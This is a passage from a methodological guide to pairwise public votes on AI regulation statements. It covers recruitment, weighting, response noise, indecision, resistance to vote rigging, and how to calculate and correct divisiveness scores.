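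Forty votes may be too many for volunteers, who averaged 22 in New York and 31 in New Jersey. A block of seven statements has 21 pairs, and adding three common pairs and one repeated pair brings the total to 25 votes. Getting 300 people to vote on each statement then takes about 1,290 participants instead of 1,000. Someone who leaves after ten votes in the block will still have voted on each of its seven statements almost three times on average.

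If the organiser only wants to compare known groups, such as age groups, random pairs are better than blocks, even with a short pool. If the pool has to stay at 136 statements, 40,000 votes on random pairs will be enough to rank statements by popularity and to list gaps larger than about 16 points between two equal groups, but not to rank statements by vote-based divisiveness.

The plan is worth testing on simulated voters before real people vote. The organiser can create 1,000 voters who agree on everything apart from random error, and another 1,000 who split into two camps on three of the statements, then run each group through the planned design. If the analysis finds camps in the first group or misses them in the second, the organiser can still remove statements from the pool or pay for more votes.

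## Recruiting participants and allowing for how they answer

Unlike simulated voters, which make only the mistakes programmed into them, real participants decide whether to take part, how long to stay and how carefully to read, and a few may want to rig the result. Any of this can hide a real division or create a false one, even if the organiser has chosen the statements and pairs well.

### Quota samples and open votes

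An organiser can let anyone vote or pay a recruiter for a quota sample, which has a fixed number of places for each age group, gender and region. The 2023 vote on AI safety used a sample matched to the US population, while New Jersey's vote was open to any private-sector worker. Open votes cost less, but the organiser has little control over who takes part.

The French and Brazilian platforms of 2022 were open to anyone. Navarrete and colleagues promoted them through social media and their own universities, and a newspaper in Toulouse wrote about the French one. Participation was highest around Toulouse and Recife, where the researchers worked. Men made up 72% of participants in France and 61% in Brazil, and many participants had a master's degree or a doctorate. In France, 690 people placed themselves on the left and 154 on the right.

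Imbalances in who votes affect the ranking. In Brazil, equal pay for men and women in the same job ranked second among women and 22nd among men. It came 11th overall and would probably have come higher if more women had voted.

A one-sided sample can also make a disputed statement look like common ground. Suppose half the public always chooses statement S and the other half never does:

| Share of the sample that always chooses S | S's win rate | Chance that two participants disagree about S |
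|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 90% | 90 | 18% |
| 100% | 100 | 0% |

The last row is the case described earlier, where only one camp votes. But even with the 90% sample, a drafter would mistake S for a popular rule with a few opponents.

Quotas protect against this only for the characteristics they cover. A sample can match the country on age, gender and region and still consist mostly of people who use AI every day, if those are the people who accept an invitation to vote on it. An organiser looking for division should add quotas for whatever might divide people on AI rules, such as party, use of AI and whether AI could replace their job. Pairwise voting can be used with such quotas. Salganik and Levy describe it as a new way of interacting with participants, not a new way of sampling them, and suggest combining it with commercial online panels or random samples from official records.

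Recruiting equal numbers from two groups allows a more precise comparison between them than recruiting in proportion to the population. In the earlier example of 1,000 people voting on 136 statements, the gap between two equal groups had a typical chance error of 4.1 points. If the groups were split 82 to 18, like the French left and right, the error would be 5.4 points. The organiser can recruit equal numbers and correct the overall ranking afterwards.

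### What weighting can and cannot repair

That correction, called weighting, counts some people's votes more than others' so that the sample matches the population. A French proposal to deport foreign offenders at the end of their sentence had a win rate of 28.4 on the left and 61.2 on the right. Because the left supplied 82% of the two sides' preferences, combining them without weighting gives a win rate of about 34. Counting each right-wing participant about four and a half times would give both sides equal influence and a win rate of about 45.

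Weighting leaves the gap between left and right at 32.8 points, because counting a whole group more heavily doesn't change the win rate within it. An organiser can therefore compare known groups even in a lopsided sample, as long as the smaller group is big enough and its members are typical of that group. Weighting can change the overall ranking and vote-based divisiveness a lot, because both combine everyone's votes.

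Weighting makes the overall result less precise. With these weights, the 844 French participants provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted people would, because the 154 participants on the right carry so much of the total weight.

A bigger problem is that the right-wing people who took part may differ from those who didn't. Suppose 20% of right-wing voters are graduates, and S has a win rate of 50 among them and 90 among the others. S's true win rate on the right is then 82. If its win rate on the left is 30, the real gap is 52 points. But a poll whose only right-wing participants are graduates will show a gap of 20, however heavily the organiser weights them. Weighting by party and education together would help, but only if some right-wing non-graduates had taken part.

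Something like this may have happened in France. Right-wing participants supported left-wing proposals more than 56% of the time, while left-wing participants supported right-wing proposals less than 30% of the time. The right-wing voters who heard about a university's website may have been unusually moderate. Navarrete and colleagues conclude only that the right was more accepting within their sample, and say the study would need to be repeated with a representative one.

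An organiser also can't weight by characteristics that nobody recorded. The French questionnaire didn't ask about religion or trust in institutions. It was voluntary and appeared only after about 20 proposals, and 1,175 of the nearly 2,000 participants answered it.

Weighting can make a sample more representative, but it doesn't correct errors in people's answers. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) reports answer errors linked to age and race in opt-in samples, whose members volunteer. Correcting for the age-related errors after making the sample more representative brought the estimates closer to known benchmarks.

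### People who cast hundreds of votes

When people can vote as often as they like, a few enthusiasts can outvote everyone else. Suppose 950 people cast 20 votes each and 50 people cast 400 each. The 50 make up only 5% of participants but cast just over half of the votes. If S has a win rate of 40 among ordinary voters and 80 among the enthusiasts, its overall score depends on the method of counting:

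| Method | S's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | 61 |
| Stop everyone at 40 votes | 44 |
| Count every person equally | 42 |

All Our Ideas counts every vote equally in the scores on its website, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. For their own analysis, Salganik and Levy used a slower model that estimates each person's opinions and then averages across people. In both case studies, the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.95, so heavy voters don't seem to have changed those rankings much.

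But much of the data this model uses to fill in missing opinions comes from people who vote a lot. Salganik and Levy give the example of a city where all vegans love bicycles, everyone else hates them, and vegans cast more votes. If a participant never saw a statement about bike racks, the model estimates their opinion of it mainly from the vegans' votes.

Heavy voters have even more influence on the search for division, which depends on people who vote on the same statement more than once. With 136 statements and random pairs, someone who casts 400 votes sees S about six times, while most people who cast 20 never see it. If the organiser lists every case of two votes on S by the same person, about 96% of them will come from the 50 enthusiasts, so the result would mostly measure how divided the enthusiasts are.

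A cap on votes is easy to explain, but it turns away people who are willing to continue. Counting every person equally makes the scores noisier, because someone who casts a single vote gets as much influence as someone who casts 400. A compromise is to keep all the votes but limit each person's total weight to, say, 20 votes, so that each vote by someone who casts 400 counts as one twentieth of a vote. When looking for division, the organiser should average each person's votes on a statement before comparing people.

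These remedies work only if the website can identify returning participants. All Our Ideas has no login, and it starts a new session after ten minutes of inactivity or when someone switches browsers. In the New York survey, a fault split 52 sessions into 710 before Salganik and Levy corrected the data. Weighting every session equally would have given those 52 visitors almost 14 times their proper influence. Giving each participant a personal link avoids this problem.

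### Consistency and transitivity

Navarrete and colleagues measured how orderly people's answers were in two ways. Consistency is the share of repeated pairs that a person puts in the same order each time. Transitivity is the share of triples of statements that don't form a cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, those preferences form a cycle, and no ranking of the three fits their answers.

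| | France | Brazil | Tossing a coin for every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 79.2% | 89.2% | 50% |
| Transitivity | 82.6% | 74.6% | 75% |

Coin flips would avoid a cycle 75% of the time, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. Brazilian participants were therefore very consistent when they saw a pair again, but produced as many cycles as coin flips would.

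Careless clicks can't easily explain both the rate of changed answers and the rate of cycles. Suppose everyone has a fixed ranking and clicks on the wrong statement with probability e. Two answers to the same pair then differ with probability 2e(1 − e), and answers to the three pairs in a triple form a cycle half as often, with probability e(1 − e). In France, 20.8% of repeated answers differed, so about 10.4% of triples should have been cycles, but 17.4% were. In Brazil, the predicted rate is 5.4% and the actual rate was 25.4%.

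One possible reason is that people remembered their first answers. Another is that they judged different pairs by different standards, such as safety in one and cost in the next. Navarrete and colleagues note that participants were unlikely to rank the same two proposals twice, so the difference between the countries may not mean much.

Deleting everyone who contradicts themselves can exaggerate a division. In the earlier example, three quarters of people choose at random, an eighth always choose S and an eighth never do. If the organiser repeats one pair containing S and deletes everyone who changes their answer, the sample loses half of the people who choose at random, and the share with firm views rises from 25% to 40%.

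### Random answers, screen position and unfamiliar words

Random answers pull every win rate towards 50. If a statement's true win rate is 70 in one group and 30 in another, and a fifth of all answers are random, the measured rates will be 66 and 34, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32.

There is good evidence that such noise is common in forced choices. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight prominent studies that asked people to choose between two profiles, such as two political candidates who differ in several ways. They found that much of the variation in answers was effectively random. In a lecture on the same research, King (2025) said the evidence consisted of 137,785 answers from 9,472 people. Two short statements are easier to compare than two detailed profiles, so pairwise votes may be less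 noisy.

The guide to a software package for correcting the problem, projoint's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias*, warns that uncorrected noise understates people's preferences and makes them look indifferent. It recommends adding a single repeated question. For a pairwise vote, a rough correction is

real gap ≈ measured gap / √(2 × consistency − 1).

The French consistency of 0.792 gives a square root of 0.76, so a measured gap of 20 points suggests a real gap of about 26. The correction increases the margin of error by the same proportion. It also assumes that people make mistakes equally often on every pair, and the correction will be too small if they remember their first answers.

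Random answers can create a gap between groups as well as shrink one. Suppose S has a true win rate of 80 among both younger and older people, but 30% of the younger group's answers are random and only 5% of the older group's are. The measured rates will be 71 for the younger group and 78.5 for the older group. The organiser should therefore calculate consistency separately for each group before reporting a difference between them.

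Some of the noise comes from where statements appear on the screen. If 10% of people always click on the left, a statement that would otherwise win 50% of its votes will win 55% if it always appears there. Putting each statement on a random side removes this advantage, but those clicks still act as random answers and shrink the real gaps between statements' win rates by a tenth. The organiser can measure the habit by counting left-hand wins. In 40,000 votes with random sides, the left should win 50% of the time, give or take half a point, if nobody favours a side. If it wins 52%, about 4% of votes probably went to the left regardless of the statements.

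Rankings have a similar problem. On the French platform, someone who left a list of four proposals in its original order would have added six preferences that reflected only the layout. Navarrete and colleagues removed participants who almost never changed the order.

Participants may click faster and read less as they tire. The organiser can check for this by comparing the time per vote and the share of left-hand clicks in the first ten votes with those in the last ten. The 40-vote design in the previous section repeats a pair at the end, so it would measure consistency when people are most tired. A second repeat halfway through would show whether answers become less consistent.

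An earlier question can also influence the next one. After a pair about faked election videos, people may still be thinking about elections when they judge the next pair. Showing the pairs in a different random order to each person spreads this influence across all the statements. Seeing other people's opinions can also influence votes, so All Our Ideas shows the results on a separate screen from voting. The French and Brazilian platforms hid which candidate had proposed each policy, to keep people's attention on the policy itself. A vote on AI rules should likewise leave out which party or company supports a rule.

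Technical terms are especially risky because some groups know them better than others. "Red-teaming", for example, means trying to make an AI model misbehave to find its faults. Suppose a statement requiring it would have a win rate of 80 among people who understand the term, while everyone else chooses at random. If 90% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates understand it, the win rates will be 77 and 62. Vocabulary alone causes this gap, though it looks like a division over safety testing. A highly educated sample like the French one would probably not have revealed it. The wording "AI companies pay outsiders to look for dangerous faults before release" avoids the problem.

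The "I can't decide" button gives people an alternative to guessing. It accounted for 10% of responses in New York (3,178 of 31,893) and about 7% in a similar international vote on education. The scores leave these responses out, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose 45 people in one group choose statement S, 45 choose the other statement and 10 can't decide, while in another group the numbers are 15, 15 and 70. S has a win rate of 50 in both groups, but the first group is split, while most of the second can't decide. The organiser should publish the share of undecided answers for each pair and group.

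### When one person has several priorities

People may click "I can't decide" because they don't care or because they care about both sides. Flanigan and Si modeled this difference mathematically in July 2026. They study decision rules that apply to many cases, such as a rule for allocating donated kidneys. To try to learn which rule a person wants, researchers often describe one case at a time and ask the person to choose between two outcomes.

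In the model, a person has several priorities, such as saving the most lives or treating groups equally. Each priority ranks all possible rules and has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. When the person compares two outcomes, the model adds up the weighted support for each, giving totals a and b.

- If a + b is below a threshold, no priority has much at stake and the person is indifferent.
- If a + b is above the threshold but the difference between a and b is small compared with their sum, the person is in conflict.
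- Otherwise the person prefers the outcome with more support.

Suppose someone has to choose between making AI companies publish their models' code and making them keep it secret. Their support for publication is 0.40, because they value openness, and their support for secrecy is 0.45, because they value security. The sum is 0.85 and the difference only 0.05, so this person is in conflict. Someone whose support for the two options is 0.02 and 0.01 is indifferent. The standard models for analysing pairwise votes use only the difference in support, which is close to zero for both people.

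Flanigan and Si identify two ways in which forced choices between outcomes can fail. The first is that some priorities concern the whole rule rather than any single case. In their example, a rule has to give each of two goods to one of two people, and a respondent wants both people to get a fair share. The respondent can't say who should get the first good without knowing who gets the second. Half of the possible rules give a reason to choose one recipient and half give an equally strong reason to choose the other, so the wish for fairness favors neither.

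If the person also slightly prefers a relative, the answers will show only that preference. Suppose fairness has a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. The best rule gives each recipient one good and scores 0.95 on the person's priorities. An analyst who relies on the answers will choose the rule that gives both goods to the relative, which scores 0.10. Flanigan and Si prove that more answers of the same kind can't solve this problem, because people with very different weights on fairness would answer identically.

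In a vote on statements, people judge rules directly, so this failure doesn't apply in quite the same way. But their views on one rule can depend on which other rules are included. Someone might support requiring government approval for powerful models only if companies don't have to pay for the damage those models cause. They can't express that condition by choosing between government approval and a yearly report. An organiser who suspects such a link can add a separate question that offers whole packages of rules.

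The second failure occurs when people who feel torn have to answer anyway. Some evidence suggests that such conflict is common. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, each covering three choices, and found hesitation, changes of mind or other signs of indecision in 18 of them. They then simulated people who settled such choices by tossing a coin, following their most important priority, or favoring whoever was most like themselves. The error in the estimated weights was 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights were only 0.5 to 2.6% worse on average, but 17 to 39% worse in the worst cases.

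Favoring people like oneself could also create a division in a vote on AI rules. Imagine that 100 younger and 100 older people choose between two statements:

- AI companies pay for apprenticeships for people under 25.
- AI companies pay for retraining for people over 50.

Suppose that in each age group of 100 people, 30 prefer the apprenticeships, 30 prefer the retraining and 40 are torn. If those 40 have to choose and pick the statement that helps their own age group, the apprenticeships will win 70% of the votes among the young and 30% among the old. Letting people answer "undecided" would show that the two groups have the same views.

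Flanigan and Si propose such a button as their first remedy, and in their simulations it also made learning faster. When people with a moderate amount of indecision could report it, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. With forced choices the error was 0.16, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the analysis assumed. Discarding undecided answers, as All Our Ideas does, was worst, with an error of 0.34. A single button for both conflict and indifference worked almost as well as separate ones.

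The simulated people reported their indecision accurately. Real participants might say they are undecided to avoid thinking, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The method also chose each question to be as informative as possible, so the benefit may be smaller when pairs are chosen at random.

They also suggest asking people to describe their priorities in their own words and using the descriptions to interpret the votes, though they haven't tested this with real participants. An organiser could try a simple version by asking some undecided participants what made the choice difficult. A draft would need different changes if people answered "I want both" than if they answered "I don't know what this means".

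### How hard it is to rig the vote

The example with 136 statements supports Salganik and Levy's argument that pairwise votes are hard to manipulate because voters can't choose their pairs. Only one pair in 68 contains statement S. If S has 588 votes and a win rate of 50, raising the rate to 60 takes 147 extra wins, and someone would have to cast about 10,000 votes to get them. At eight seconds per vote, that would take a person 22 hours, though a computer program could do it much faster.

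Fake votes are a greater risk where small changes affect the ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, visitors vote on pairs of answers from different models. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) reports simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred fake votes were enough to improve a model's position. The most efficient attacks involved voting on every pair that came up, not just those that included the promoted model.

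An attacker may also want to make a statement look divisive, for example to keep it out of the draft. Colley and colleagues tested a simple attack in which every fake voter copies the overall popularity ranking, except that half put the target statement first and half put it last. In simulations with 100 honest voters and eight statements, about 35 fake voters were enough to turn the least divisive statement into the most divisive one. Because the fake supporters and opponents balance each other, a statement that starts with a win rate of 50 keeps it, and an organiser who watches only the popularity ranking will see nothing unusual.

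This result doesn't contradict Salganik and Levy's argument, which applies to long lists. Each fake voter in the simulation ranked all eight statements, which is equivalent to casting seven votes on pairs that include the target. With 136 statements and random pairs, more than half of fake accounts that cast 40 votes would never see the target.

The honest voters in that simulation also had random rankings, which made the order of divisiveness easy to change. Colley and colleagues found that the attack needed more fake voters when the honest ones had similar opinions. They suspect that adding 35% more voters to a large public vote would be hard to do unnoticed. In New Jersey, that would have meant 770 extra participants. But they point out that a cleverer method might need fewer.

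Some designs that make division easier to find also make it easier to fake. Suppose the website gives each person a block of nine statements out of 30, so that each statement appears in 30% of blocks. An attacker who wants to make one statement look divisive can restart the session until it appears, which takes three or four attempts on average, and then vote on it eight times. The organiser can prevent this by tying each block to a personal link, so that restarting brings back the same statements.

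The French and Brazilian platforms both suffered cyberattacks. Navarrete and colleagues flagged accounts as suspicious if they met any of six conditions, such as voting without having accepted the consent form, judging more proposals than existed, or getting a low average score from Google's bot-detection tool. They removed 57 participants in France and 37 in Brazil. When they put the suspicious votes back, about 97% of pairs of proposals kept the same order in the popularity ranking. The attack that Colley and colleagues describe is designed to change divisiveness, so an organiser should repeat the comparison for the divisiveness ranking too.

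The attack's fake voters agree with the popularity ranking on every pair except those containing one statement, and they never contradict themselves. Real people rarely vote like that, which makes the attack easier to detect. But a careful attacker can add some random answers, so the organiser should also look for bursts of new accounts and for many accounts voting with the same timing. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, since everyone in an office or university may have the same one.

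Preventing fake accounts is more reliable than finding them later, but it can affect who takes part. Salganik and Levy decided against a login because it might have discouraged some people more than others. If the organiser asks for a phone number, people who distrust the government may stay away, and those people could make up one side of a division over AI rules. A recruiter who already knows the participants can send each of them a single-use link without asking for more information.

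The organiser can also keep the popularity ranking secret until voting closes, because it is the only information about the honest votes that the attack by Colley and colleagues requires. It is also worth running the same attack on a copy of the data before publishing a list of divisive statements. If 20 fake participants could move a statement from the bottom of the list to the top, its position is too unreliable to guide a draft.

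## Calculating how divisive each statement is

Once voting has closed and the organiser has removed the fake accounts, there are three ways to calculate how much each statement divides people. They need different data:

| Method | Result for each statement | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Group-based | Gap in win rate between two known groups | Each voter's group, and a few hundred votes on the statement from each group |
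| Vote-based | Average gap between people who chose the statement over a rival and people who chose the rival | Several votes on the statement by the same person, stored by participant |
| Model-based | Spread of the opinions that a statistical model estimates | The same, plus an assumption about how opinions are distributed |

### Comparing known groups

For a statement i and two groups, such as left and right, group-based divisiveness is

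gap = win rate of i in the first group − win rate of i in the second group.

The organiser matches each vote to the voter's questionnaire answers, calculates each statement's win rate in the two groups being compared, and subtracts one rate from the other. The sign of the difference is worth keeping because it shows which group likes the statement more. The calculation works even if each person votes only once.

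Navarrete and colleagues compared left-wing and right-wing participants in this way. These are some of the gaps they found:

| Proposal | Overall rank | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: leave the Schengen agreements and restore border controls | 36 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 38.3 |
| France: expel radical Islamists listed in anti-terrorism files | 93 | 25.6 | 62.5 | 36.9 |
| France: create a citizen income | 7 | 66.2 | 48.6 | 17.6 |
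| Brazil: expand privatisation | 52 | 12 | 74.9 | 62.9 |

(The Schengen agreements ended routine checks at many European borders.) The French right was a small group, but chance can't plausibly explain a 38-point gap.

The researchers also measured how much each way of splitting people divided them overall. For each split, they calculated the correlation R between the two groups' win rates on all the proposals and used 1 − R² as the measure of division. Politics divided people most in both countries (69.6% in France and 100% in Brazil), followed by sex in France (27.6%) and age in Brazil (47.6%). Education and location divided people less.

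This measure gives a score of 0 both to groups with exactly opposite priorities and to groups in complete agreement, because R² is 1 whether R is −1 or 1. Reporting R itself avoids this. Chance errors also lower the correlation, especially for small groups, which makes those groups look more divided from everyone else than they are. Older Brazilians supplied only 5,243 preferences, compared with 33,685 from younger ones, so part of the division by age may be noise.

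Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, avoid both weaknesses, and their study is a good model for a vote on AI rules. They wrote short descriptions of 41 problems, from graffiti to child hunger, and showed them in pairs to representative samples of 1,763 people in the UK and 2,304 in the US. Each person answered one of three questions about six random pairs:

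- Which of two events is worse, for example one person losing their savings to a scam or one person dying in a car accident?
- Which is the worse problem in the country?
- Which should the government make a higher priority?

People could also answer that the two problems were about the same. Roughly a quarter of answers were of this kind, and the model keeps them. It gives each problem a severity in each group, subtracts the second problem's severity from the first's in the person's group, and adds a random error. If the result is above an upper threshold, the person picks the first problem. If it is below a lower threshold, they pick the second, and anything in between counts as "about the same". An organiser could treat "can't decide" answers similarly, though some people click that button because they don't understand a statement.

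Lauderdale and Blumenau then estimated the correlation between left and right as part of the model. This accounts for chance error in the estimate of each problem's severity, so noise doesn't look like disagreement.

| Question | UK, left and right | US, liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Worse event | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Worse problem in the country | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Higher priority for government | 0.82 | 0.38 |

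American liberals and conservatives largely agreed about which events were worse, but agreed much less about what the government should address first. Illegal immigration ranked first among conservatives and 35th among liberals, while unpaid student loans ranked 38th among conservatives and 13th among liberals. In the UK, illegal immigration ranked third on the right and 20th on the left.

The drop from 0.75 to 0.38 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Gaps on single problems are even less certain. Each problem appeared in about 70 votes by liberals under each question, so the gap between liberal and conservative win rates has a typical chance error of about 8 points. The researchers accept this and draw their conclusions mostly from the 41 problems together.

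The result means that the question asked in a vote on AI rules can determine how much division the organiser finds. Parties might agree when asked "Which of these is worse?" but disagree when asked "Which should the government deal with first?" The organiser should ask about rules, since that is what the drafter has to write.

A partial explanation is that American liberals and conservatives in the study disagreed more than the British left and right about how common each problem was (a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.82 in the UK). The more they disagreed about how common a problem was, the more the gap between them tended to grow from the first question to the second. An organiser who finds a gap between parties over a rule on AI scams could therefore ask both sides how common they think such scams are. If their answers are very different, publishing reliable figures might narrow the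 gap. If their answers are similar, the gap is more likely to come from a difference in values.

### Splitting people by their votes

Vote-based divisiveness doesn't need a questionnaire. To calculate it for a statement i:

1. Take a rival statement j and find everyone who voted on the pair.
2. Put the people who chose i on one side and the people who chose j on the other.
3. Calculate i's win rate on each side, using those people's votes on i against all its rivals.
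4. Take the difference between the two win rates, ignoring the sign.
5. Repeat this for every other rival and average the differences.

As a formula, with N statements in the pool:

divisiveness of i = 1/(N − 1) × sum over all rivals j of |win rate of i among those who chose i − win rate of i among those who chose j|

If everyone chose the same statement in a pair, one side is empty, so there is nothing to compare. Colley and colleagues and Endriss both count the difference as 0 in that case. Endriss adds that this is not necessarily the only valid way to measure divisiveness, or the best.

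Consider four rules:

- **A:** AI companies report serious accidents to the government.
- **B:** The government bans AI models more powerful than today's.
- **C:** AI companies choose for themselves when to release a model.
- **T:** Outside experts test every powerful model before release.

Half the people want strict rules and rank the statements B, T, A, C. The other half want mild rules and rank them A, C, T, B. Everyone votes on all six pairs.

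| Rule | Win rate | Strict half | Mild half | Gap between the halves | Vote-based divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accident reports | 67 | 33 | 100 | 67 | 44 |
| B, ban | 50 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| T, tests | 50 | 67 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| C, companies choose | 33 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 44 |

(On a scale from 0 to 1, the last column is 0.44, 1, 0.33 and 0.44.)

For example, when people compared accident reports with the ban, the mild half chose accident reports and the strict half chose the ban. Accident reports have a win rate of 100 in the mild half and 33 in the strict half, so the difference is 67. Comparing accident reports with tests splits people the same way, so the difference is again 67. Everybody preferred accident reports to letting companies choose, so that difference counts as 0. The average for accident reports is (67 + 67 + 0) / 3 ≈ 44.

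The ban and the tests both have a win rate of 50, but the ban is three times as divisive. Calculating this difference does not require knowing who belongs to which half.

A zero can reflect either agreement or too little data. The two halves are 67 points apart on accident reports, but the score is only 44 because one of the three rivals never beat that statement. The lower score is defensible if hundreds of people voted on the pair and all agreed. But if only four people voted on it and each was equally likely to choose either statement, they would still all agree one time in eight. The organiser should treat pairs with so few votes as missing and average over the remaining rivals.

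The opposite problem occurs when 999 people choose accident reports and one person chooses the rival statement. That person's other votes can then move the score as much as everyone else's combined, because they are the only person on their side. Requiring at least 20 people on each side, except where a large number of voters nearly all agree, would prevent this.

### What the votes showed in France and Brazil

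These proposals had the highest vote-based scores in the study by Navarrete and colleagues:

| Proposal | Rank by win rate | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| **France (120 proposals)** | | |
| Call an assembly to write a new constitution | 11 | 53.6 |
| Send no French soldiers to Ukraine | 89 | 53.2 |
| Put French law above international law in the constitution | 38 | 51.8 |
| Restore ENA, the national school of administration | 117 | 50.8 |
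| Grant French nationality only by descent or merit | 27 | 50.6 |
| **Brazil (67 proposals)** | | |
| Revoke the spending ceiling | 41 | 70.7 |
| Expand privatisation | 52 | 67.8 |
| Invest in the armed forces | 67 | 67.3 |
| Keep current labour laws | 60 | 61 |
| Regularise land ownership and strengthen access to firearms | 66 | 60.5 |

The French proposals range from near the top of the popularity ranking to near the bottom, which fits the weak link between popularity and divisiveness described earlier. All five Brazilian proposals are in the lower half, and less popular proposals in Brazil tended to be somewhat more divisive, even after the researchers allowed for gaps between groups. The researchers found no link between popularity and divisiveness in a survey about sushi or in the rankings of Olympic ice-dance judges.

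Privatisation is near the top by both methods in Brazil. In France, leaving Schengen has the largest gap between left and right, but its vote-based score isn't among the five highest. Win rate and the gaps by politics, sex, age, education, location and type of area together accounted for 54% of the variation in vote-based divisiveness in Brazil and only 22% in France.

Navarrete and colleagues conclude that division has many dimensions, some of which their questionnaire didn't cover. They may be right, and the main attraction of the method is that it can find divisions nobody thought to ask about. But random error in the scores would also leave much of the variation unexplained, and the divisiveness ranking needs far more votes to stabilize than the popularity ranking does.

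One of their checks suggests that error or the choice of score plays a large part. They recalculated divisiveness with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a stronger opponent earns more points. For popularity, Elo and win rates put about 96% of pairs of French proposals in the same order. For divisiveness, they agreed on only 46% of French pairs and 49% of Brazilian ones, where chance alone would give about 50%.

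This may be because Elo ratings all start equal and move with each vote, so the gap between two sides depends partly on how many votes each side cast. Whatever the cause, at least one of the two French rankings must reflect the method more than it reflects French opinion.

The researchers also looked for division in the table of results for each pair, without tracking who cast each vote. They split the table into separate patterns, and the main one was almost identical to the popularity ranking. Another, which accounted for 0.3% of the variation in the French table, shared 19% of its variation with divisiveness. In Brazil the best match shared 13%. This weak connection isn't surprising, because two publics can have the same totals for every pair even if only one of them is split into camps.

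### The floor under the vote-based score

The largest reported gap between the French left and right was 38.3 points, yet five proposals had vote-based scores above 50. Some divisions may cut across left and right. But part of the difference comes from a flaw in the calculation, because the vote that sorts people into two sides also counts towards those sides' win rates.

The problem is clearest when 1,000 people cast one vote each. Statement i's win rate is 100 among people who chose it over j and 0 among those who chose j. The difference is 100 for every pair, so every statement looks fully divisive, even if everyone chose at random.

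More votes per person reduce the problem. Suppose each person who voted on the pair cast k votes on i in total, including the one that sorted them. Let g be the real gap between the two sides in the other k − 1 votes. On the side that chose i, the sorting vote adds one win out of k. On the other side, it adds one loss. The measured gap is therefore

measured gap = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × g.

If everyone votes by coin toss, the real gap g is 0 and the measured gap is at its floor of 1/k. The floor is 25 points with four votes on i per person and 12.5 points with eight. If k is 4 and the measured gap is 55 points, the real gap is (55 − 25) / 0.75 = 40 points.

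Ignoring the sign of each difference creates a second floor. Even with no real gap, chance puts one side a little ahead, and these errors can't cancel out when averaged over rivals. The table shows both floors for the four designs compared earlier, if 1,000 people decide every vote by coin toss.

| Design | Votes on i per person (k) | Floor with the sorting vote | Floor without it |
|---|---|---|---|
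| 136 statements, random pairs | 1.6 | about 65 | about 45 |
| 136 statements, blocks of nine | 8 | 13 | about 16 |
| 30 statements, random pairs | 3.6 | 28 | 5 |
| 30 statements, blocks of nine | 8 | 13 | 3 |

With 136 statements and random pairs, a statement that divides nobody would score about 65. Removing the sorting vote can't lower that score much because too few other votes remain. With 30 statements, removing it lowers the score to a few points.

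The floor can also change the order of the statements. If each person voted on most statements four times but on a late one only twice, the late statement has a floor of 50 instead of 25 and will look more divisive even if people are no more divided on it.

Rankings have a higher floor than separate votes. Colley and colleagues consider a population in which every possible ranking of m statements is equally common, and give each statement a score of 1/(m − 1). That is correct for people who toss a separate coin for each pair. But someone who ranks statements at random still produces votes that fit together, since a statement that happens to beat one rival is probably high in the list and beats others too. Counting all the rankings gives

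(m + 1) / (3 × (m − 1)),

which is 2/3 for three statements, not 1/2. For large pools it approaches 1/3.

This matters for the French scores, which came from rankings of a few proposals at a time. If participants ranked five proposals per screen at random and saw each proposal on only one screen, the formula with m = 5 would give 50 points, close to the highest scores in France. The figure would be lower if some participants ranked the same proposal on several screens, and real people don't rank at random. Still, a French score of about 50 doesn't by itself show that a proposal split people into camps.

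The formula that Navarrete and colleagues published includes the sorting vote. They also published their functions in the Center for Collective Learning's free code library, *ComChoice*, whose description doesn't mention the issue. An organiser can test any such program in a few minutes by running it on one random vote from each of 1,000 invented people. If every statement scores 100, the program includes the sorting vote.

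The organiser can correct the score as follows:

1. **Leave out the sorting vote.** When comparing people who chose i with people who chose j, calculate i's win rate only from its pairs with other statements. If the votes come from rankings, leave out everything from the same screen.
2. **Measure the remaining floor.** For each pair, shuffle the answers among the people who voted on it, and recalculate all the scores. This keeps the result of every pair but breaks the link between one person's votes. Repeat it 1,000 times and average.
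3. **Publish both numbers.** A statement that scores 30 with a shuffled average of 5 deserves attention, while one that scores 30 with an average of 28 doesn't. Subtracting the average would correct too much for very divisive statements, because chance adds little to a large gap.

Shuffling works best with dozens of votes per pair, because with only four or five, many answers go back to the person who gave them.

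Leaving out the sorting vote also requires a reasonably large pool of statements. In the example with four rules, the ban then scores 100 and the others score 33 each, so accident reports no longer look more divisive than tests. This happens because each rule is compared with only three others, and leaving out one comparison removes a third of its votes. With 30 statements, it removes one comparison in 29.

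Margins of error need similar care. Navarrete and colleagues drew random halves of their data 30 times and averaged the scores. If each half consists of randomly chosen votes, it includes fewer votes per person. Someone with four votes on i, including the sorting vote, would keep only about 2.5 on average in the halves that contain the sorting vote, and the floor would rise from 25 to 40 points. Drawing people at random and keeping all their votes avoids this.

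### Estimating everyone's opinions with a model

A statistical model can analyse votes on different pairs together. Salganik and Levy's model for wiki surveys starts with an opinion matrix, a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. The entry θ(p, i) is how much person p values statement i. For New York, the table had 1,397 rows and 269 columns, or about 376,000 entries.

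Nobody can observe these values directly, so the model connects them to votes:

chance that p chooses i over j = Φ(θ(p, i) − θ(p, j))

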